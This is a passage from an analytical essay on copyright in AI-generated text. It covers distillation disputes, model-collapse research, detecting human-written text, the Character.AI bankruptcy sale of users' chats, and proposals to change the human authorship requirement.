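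The provider may struggle to enforce its terms in an American court, even against a customer. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X tried to use its terms and other state-law claims to stop a company from copying and selling public posts. X did not own the copyright in its users' posts, and Judge Alsup held that federal copyright law barred claims that would give X a private copyright system. A company that trains a model on the provider's output could make the same argument if nobody owns that output. The provider would answer that a promise not to build a competing model restricts more than copying. That distinction is reasonable, but it also makes the promise look like a restraint on competition, which courts can examine on separate grounds.

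Copyright in model output would not necessarily help OpenAI or Anthropic, because their terms assign any rights in the output to the user, and a distiller (someone who trains another model on that output) is a user if it has an account. If section 9(3) of the UK Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies, the distiller could own the text it is accused of misusing, unless breaking the terms undid the assignment.

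Providers therefore rely heavily on detecting and blocking suspicious accounts. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is accurate, the companies broke their agreements with Anthropic, which is a stronger complaint than the reuse of its output alone.

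Critics find it inconsistent for companies that trained on other people's writing without permission to object when rivals train on their models' output. The companies' copyright claim is the weaker one, because a novelist owns the sentences a developer copies, while a provider in the United States generally doesn't own its model's replies. The provider does control access to its model, a kind of control that a novelist gives up by publishing.

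### When models learn from other models

A developer that trains on model output saves money but may lose some of the variety in human writing. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains a rare expression. The chance that the expression never appears in a random sample of 1,000 sentences is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model trained only on a sample without the expression will rarely or never use it, so the next model, trained on that model's output, has even less chance of learning it. Over many generations the unusual material disappears and the models' mistakes accumulate, a process called model collapse.

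Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text generated by the first, and repeated the cycle. Given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original articles in each round.

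Developers do not discard their old data every time they train a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic procedure in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, adding each model generation's output to all the earlier data. Their language models, trained on simple children's stories, got worse when new output replaced the old data but not when the data accumulated.

They also proved the difference for a simple statistical model, linear regression. Let E be the error of the first model. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n × E. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

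E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

After ten generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by no more than 1.55. However long the process continues, accumulation never multiplies the error by more than π²/6, or about 1.64.

Accumulating data has a practical drawback, because each generation trains on more data than the last. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let the data accumulate but trained each model on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of collapse and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its mathematical setting, even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the other results, since a model can stop improving without getting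 worse.

The type of generated text also matters. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures. Large training runs reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster when a third of the ordinary web text was replaced with web pages that a model had rephrased. Textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch were less useful and showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

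By that measure, the handbook's 1,000 rephrased words may be good training material even though the author's copyright in them is weak. The 3,000 unchanged words are more doubtful, but a developer that checks them for accuracy and mixes them with human writing may still benefit. The experiments give developers a reason to keep human text and to know which text is human. They do not support the prediction that models will collapse just because the web fills with machine writing.

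### Buying text that a person wrote

A developer who wants human-written text has to find it among books and web pages whose authors often don't disclose whether they used a model. AI-text detectors solve more of this problem than one might expect.

Suppose a developer is offered 1,000 books, 400 of which people wrote without a model's help. If models generated the other 600 entirely, a filter as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 was in the tests by Desai and colleagues would miss 21 of them, and about 5 per cent of the remaining books would be machine-generated. If people supplied the ideas for those 600 books and a model worked on the prose, the filter would miss 114, or about 22 per cent of what remained. The developer could therefore remove most wholly generated books but would struggle to remove mixed text. Real collections will also contain books by people who have disguised the model's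 style.

Paying people to write new text does not guarantee human-written text. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 online workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the summaries were produced with a language model. In a later experiment, asking workers not to use models and making copying and pasting harder roughly halved such use. Workers paid by the task can earn more if a model helps them finish faster, and this incentive does not depend on copyright.

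Buyers can avoid generated text more easily by checking publication dates. Few books published before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 contain much of it, so an old catalogue needs little filtering. HarperCollins offered such books, but nobody has shown that the buyer chose them to avoid generated text. Older non-fiction may have been the easiest to license.

For a new book, the author's provenance record could serve the same purpose. The handbook's author could sell the 4,000 typed words with dated drafts and a promise that no model wrote them, and offer the rest separately. Few licensing contracts are public, so it is unclear whether a buyer would pay more for this. A single 4,000-word text is also too small for a developer to negotiate over, so any premium would be more likely to go to a publisher or an authors' society that could verify thousands of books at once.

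### The sale of Character.AI's chats

In a chat log, a user types some messages and a model generates the replies, so under the U.S. Copyright Office's view the user owns the creative parts of their own messages and nobody owns the rest. The logs still have commercial value because they record what people ask for and how they react to the answers, and because outsiders can't collect them from the web.

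The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, put its users' chat logs up for auction. The service had more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). On 14 November 2026 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its initial bidder, at $10 million plus some liabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder had existed for one day.

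The contract for Character.AI's $10m sale required a court order moving the chats to the buyer without asking users for further consent. Character.AI's assurances in the contract about privacy and the protection of minors lapsed when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject these terms. They argued that the company had promised not to sell personal information, and that the buyer could ignore deletion requests or resell the chats. Some of the conversations concern self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and each is linked to a profile and an internet address, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

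Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said it would transfer chats only so that users could keep using their accounts, and would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s. The judge still had to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

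Excluding minors answers one of the states' main objections. It does not limit what the buyer may do with adults' conversations, and the contract signed in November contained no such limit. Nothing published so far establishes that the buyer plans to train models on those conversations.

The winning bid comes to about $1.70 for each remaining American account, but it also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, so the price of the chats cannot be worked out from it. Users will receive none of the money. Their copyright in their own messages gives them little leverage, because online services normally take a broad licence to use what people type. The states relied on privacy and consumer protection law, which applies to the conversation regardless of who wrote each line.

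### How much of this depends on authorship

The strongest evidence that authorship rules affect this market comes from registration. In *Bartz*, an owner could receive about $3,150 or nothing, depending on whether they had registered in time. But this requirement excluded even books written entirely by people, so it shows the effect of a filing rule more than that of the authorship threshold. There is no comparable case in which a developer refused to pay for a text because a model had written part of it.

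Distillation, or training one model on another's output, is well documented, and the lack of copyright in that output removes one obstacle to it. Low cost is probably the more important motive. Developers' use of pirated books suggests that usable answers at a cent each would attract them even if they had to risk a copyright claim. Providers would probably restrict access to their models with or without copyright, because suing a foreign laboratory is slow.

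The least certain effect of the authorship threshold is its effect on the quality of later models. American law gives some writers a reason to hide generated text, which makes the text harder to filter out of training data, and training on it can harm a model under some conditions. Each step is plausible, but no study has measured the whole chain. Crowd workers hide their use of models even when no copyright is at stake, and many self-published authors never register their books, so a good deal of unlabelled machine text would exist under any authorship rule.

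Researchers could test whether authorship rules affect disclosure by comparing countries with different rules, or Britain before and after a repeal of section 9(3). To test the effect on prices, they would need to see licensing contracts and compare what developers pay for similar collections with and without a warranty that people wrote the text.

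## Proposals to change the authorship threshold

A legislator who wanted to change these incentives would have four main options, each with a different result for the handbook's 3,000 unchanged words.

| Rule | Owner of the 3,000 unchanged words |
|---|---|
| Keep the human authorship requirement | Nobody |
| Accept detailed prompts as authorship | The person, if the prompts were detailed enough |
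| Create a shorter, weaker right for machine output | The person, for a few years |
| Protect all output in full and name an owner by statute | Whoever the statute names, for decades |

In the United States, the decision to change the authorship threshold belongs to Congress, where debate has mostly been about AI training. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that copyright remains an unclear area of AI policy, although members have already proposed laws on rogue agents, data centres and privacy.

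### What copyright has to pay for

The usual economic argument for copyright is that writing a book may take a year but copying it takes seconds, so without copyright a rival who never paid the writer could undercut the publisher. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (2025), economists weigh this problem against the social cost of exclusive rights, which raise prices for readers and make it more expensive for later writers to build on existing work. If a text costs almost nothing to make, people will make it without copyright protection, so protecting it adds only the social cost.

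Suppose the 3,000 words cost $1 to generate and would earn $300 before a rival copies them. The publisher profits without copyright. But if an accountant must spend twenty hours checking the advice at $50 an hour, the chapter costs $1,001, and the publisher loses about $700 unless something stops the rival. The economic case for protecting generated text is strongest when, as here, the text is expensive to get right.

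American law already covers part of that expense, because copyright protects the accountant's creative changes. The hours spent verifying figures or reading forty drafts to pick one earn no protection, but under *Feist* the same is true of human-written works. Copyright in the wording would also be an unreliable way to recover the cost of checking, because a rival could take every verified fact and have a model reword the chapter for another dollar. The right would still be worth something, because the rival would have to check the new version for errors.

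The amount of material already produced suggests that people will generate plenty without copyright. Reimers and Waldfogel found that new titles on Amazon nearly tripled in about three years. Universal Music Group told the U.S. Copyright Office that an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. Guadamuz observes that many AI artists want attention and don't care about copyright, and that some let others reuse their characters. This evidence is weak because some of the people who published this material may have believed they owned it, and because nobody has counted the carefully checked texts that went unwritten because a rival could copy them.

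Economic models don't settle where to set the authorship threshold either. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* describes a model by Yang and Zhang (2025) that treats the ownership of output and the rules on training as a single problem, because both affect how much new work people create and how much developers invest in better models. In their model, letting developers train freely can benefit society when human-written data is plentiful, but does harm when new human work is scarce. Legislators should therefore consider the training rules when choosing an authorship threshold. Writers could lose income both from the unpaid use of their work in training and from competition with fully protected machine text.

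### Keeping the human authorship requirement

The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on authorship, and the Library of Congress (2025) reports that the vast majority of commenters considered existing law adequate. Most EU governments gave a similar answer to a 2024 questionnaire. Supporters of the current rule include the Authors Guild and the Copyright Alliance, whose members compete with generated work, so the count is a better measure of organised opinion than of public opinion.

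Opponents of a new right make their best argument about incentives. Models generate text without any legal incentive, and letting people own the output would encourage them to publish more of it, making it harder for human writers to find readers and earn a living. The U.S. Copyright Office agreed, adding that developers already have patents, trade secrets, copyright in their own software and the advantage of reaching the market first. This is convincing about developers but less so about the volume of generated work. Refusing protection may slow its growth but clearly doesn't prevent it, since those 170 million tracks appeared without any new right.

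Some commenters argued that AI output should be protected because AI lets people with disabilities create work they otherwise could not. The Office also rejected this argument, answering that these people mostly use AI as a tool, which leaves their copyright intact. Its example was a song by Randy Travis, a country singer who has limited speech after a stroke. Another singer recorded the song, and a specially built model converted the recording into Travis's voice. The Office's answer works less well for writing, because a person who can supply ideas and fragments but struggles to compose sentences needs help with the wording, which is the part copyright protects. Elisa Shupe was among the commenters who described using AI to create despite a disability, and her registration covers only the arrangement of her novel.

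Other commenters feared that creative businesses would move to countries with more generous laws. The Office replied that the United States must follow its own Constitution, and that no large difference between countries had clearly emerged. India's decision in Thaler's case has since weakened the second point. A better reply is that an American publisher can already rely on section 9(3) in the United Kingdom, and moving there would not give it any rights in the United States.

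The main objection to the present rule is that people can't tell in advance what they own. Microsoft and GitHub warned the Copyright Office that this uncertainty makes works created with AI less commercially viable. The Office doubted that a statute could help, because ownership depends on how each work was made. Ladhani (2026), in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, proposes clearer guidance within the existing rule. Examiners would ask, in a fixed order, what the person contributed and when, how much control this gave them over the expression, and how much of the contribution is perceptible in the result. Fair use analysis similarly relies on a list of factors without a formula for weighing them.

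With this, the handbook's author would know which drafts to keep and which questions to expect, but not how much is enough. Two examiners could agree on every fact about the 1,000 rephrased words and still disagree about the outcome.

### Cooper's case against any threshold

Cooper argues in *The AI Authorship Distraction* (2025) that no authorship threshold can work, wherever a country sets it. Cooper, a legal researcher who also makes experimental music with AI, describes friends who have recorded together for months, using AI tools on some nights. They later find a folder of good songs and can't remember which parts a program generated.

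Cooper considers three ways a country could treat a folder of songs that musicians may have made with AI. It could presume that the songs have no copyright until the musicians prove otherwise, but Cooper thinks this would breach the Berne Convention, which forbids formalities as a condition of protection. It could require musicians to log every use of an AI tool, which would mean constant paperwork whose only effect is to reduce their rights. Or it could presume that the songs have copyright until somebody proves that a program generated them, which would give the musicians a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Cooper adds that this last rule would mainly discourage people with inventive methods from explaining them, because those who use AI just to save time never planned to mention it.

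Cooper thinks better detection would not solve the problem. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a passage began with a model, and finding out how much a person had since changed it would require surveillance of the whole creative process. The AI company Invoke supplied something close to that for its image *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. The Copyright Office refused to register the image until Invoke sent a sped-up video of its creation. The Office then registered the selection and arrangement of the generated parts.

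Cooper would give copyright to any work that is plainly original and has a stated author, whatever tools the author used. This creates a risk that Cooper calls copy-mining, in which companies generate huge numbers of works, hoping to sue people who later write something similar. At a cent per paragraph, a company could publish a million paragraphs about bookkeeping for $10,000. Someone who independently wrote a similar paragraph would not infringe, but might have to pay a lawyer to prove it. Cooper therefore suggests that courts require a closer resemblance before they find infringement.

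The argument about concealment is strong and is consistent with the earlier calculation of when hiding a model's use benefits the writer. The claim that thresholds are unenforceable goes too far. Nobody has to audit every work, because authorship matters mainly when someone registers, sells or sues over one, and Cooper expects most works never to reach a court. The Berne Convention also allows for disputes about authorship, since it presumes that the person named on a work is the author only until somebody proves otherwise. Desai and colleagues found that programs can now recognise nearly all fully generated text, but Cooper's doubts remain justified for mixed texts.

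A more serious problem with Cooper's remedy is that requiring closer similarity in every case would also weaken the rights of a novelist whose scenes a rival had copied in new words. Courts could apply the stricter test only to generated works, but Cooper's argument is that they can't tell which works those are.

### Accepting detailed prompts

Jason Allen is asking an American court to accept prompts as authorship, as the Beijing Internet Court did in *Li v. Liu*. A legislature could write the same rule into a statute. Supporters of the rule can rely on the comparison with photography. The rule would also give people a reason to keep their prompts and show them to others.

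Critics object that prompts contain mostly ideas, so the user would own wording that the model generated. A statute could meet this objection by protecting only the choices that the prompts specified. If a user's prompts set the order of scenes in a chapter, for example, a competitor could reuse a sentence from the chapter but not that order of scenes.

It is hard to prove that people wrote their own prompts, because a prompt log does not show whether a second model wrote them. People can already falsely claim to have written a chapter that a model generated. But if users can get copyright by writing long prompts, more people will have a reason to fake them.

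### A shorter and weaker right

Some commenters proposed a separate right for machine output. Ukraine already has a right of this kind. ImageRights International, a company that enforces copyright in images, told the U.S. Copyright Office that such a right could take account of the balance between human input and machine processing. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, saw possible benefits in faster, cheaper registration.

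Such a right is attractive because its length could match the cost of the work. A three-year right against close copying might let the publisher in the earlier example recover the $1,001 and then release the chapter to everyone. A short right would also reduce the reward for lying. In the earlier calculation, an honest claim to the handbook was worth $6,000 and a dishonest one $10,000, so concealment was profitable if the chance of exposure was below one third. If a short right raised the value of the honest claim to $9,000, concealment would be profitable only if that chance was below about 8 per cent.

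Most commenters who addressed the idea opposed it. The Consumer Technology Association said that the special right Congress created for computer chip layouts in 1984 soon became obsolete. The Copyright Office mentioned that right and a later one for boat hulls, but considered experience with them too limited to predict much about AI. The stronger objection is that a shorter right still requires a line between human and machine text. The handbook's author would have three years of protection for some sentences and a lifetime plus seventy years for others, and would still have a reason to move doubtful sentences into the second group.

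### Full protection with a named owner

Ryan Abbott, a law professor who has represented Thaler, proposed a legal presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of whatever it generates. The Brooklyn Law Incubator & Policy Clinic also asked for a new section of the Copyright Act to protect AI-generated material. The UK already has a one-sentence rule of this kind in section 9(3) of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act.

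Supporters argue that copyright exists to give the public more works, and that who or what composed them is secondary. The rule would be easy to apply because every text would have an owner, and nobody would lose rights by admitting that a model wrote a chapter. Abbott's version might surprise users because OpenAI, which owns the system behind ChatGPT, would start out as the author of the handbook's 3,000 words. OpenAI's terms would then pass the copyright to the user, but a statute that named the user directly would be simpler.

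*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* objects that full copyright is out of proportion to what many users contribute, since a small change could turn a large amount of free material into private property. Defenders reply that people won't bother to polish raw output without this reward, but creative polishing already earns copyright in the changes. The article also rejects the claim that protecting output would help pay the writers whose books trained the model, because the money would go to the user, who owes them nothing.

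In the United States, this option also faces a constitutional obstacle. The Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "authors", which the Copyright Office takes to mean humans. Congress could try to create the right under another of its powers, but opponents would probably challenge it in court.

### How the options compare

| Rule | Clarity for users | Income of human writers | Honesty about AI use | Supply of reusable text |
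|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authorship requirement | Low for mixed text | Publishers who want exclusive rights need a person to write or rewrite | Disclosure reduces the author's claim | Large, but hard to identify |
| Detailed prompts | Lower still, because courts must also judge prompts | Some of that demand shifts to people who write prompts | Better for people with good records, unchanged for others | Somewhat smaller |
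| Shorter, weaker right | Moderate, because every passage has an owner but the terms differ | Slightly more competition from protected machine text | Better, because an honest claim is worth more | The same as now, after a delay |
| Full protection | High, once the statute names the owner | The most competition | Best, because disclosure costs no copyright | Very little for decades |

The income column is the least certain, because no study has compared writers' earnings under different authorship rules. The present rule's advantage for reusable text is also smaller in practice, because a teacher who may legally copy the 3,000 words into a worksheet won't risk it if the handbook doesn't identify them. Under full protection, authors could safely label generated passages, but nobody else could use them.

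On this evidence, the strongest case is for keeping the human authorship requirement, mainly because people already publish so much generated text without any further reward. A short right is the most serious alternative, and would become more attractive if researchers found that publishers were abandoning useful, carefully checked texts because rivals copied them. A legislature can extend protection to new texts later if that evidence appears, but it would find it much harder to take back rights that companies already held in millions of generated works.
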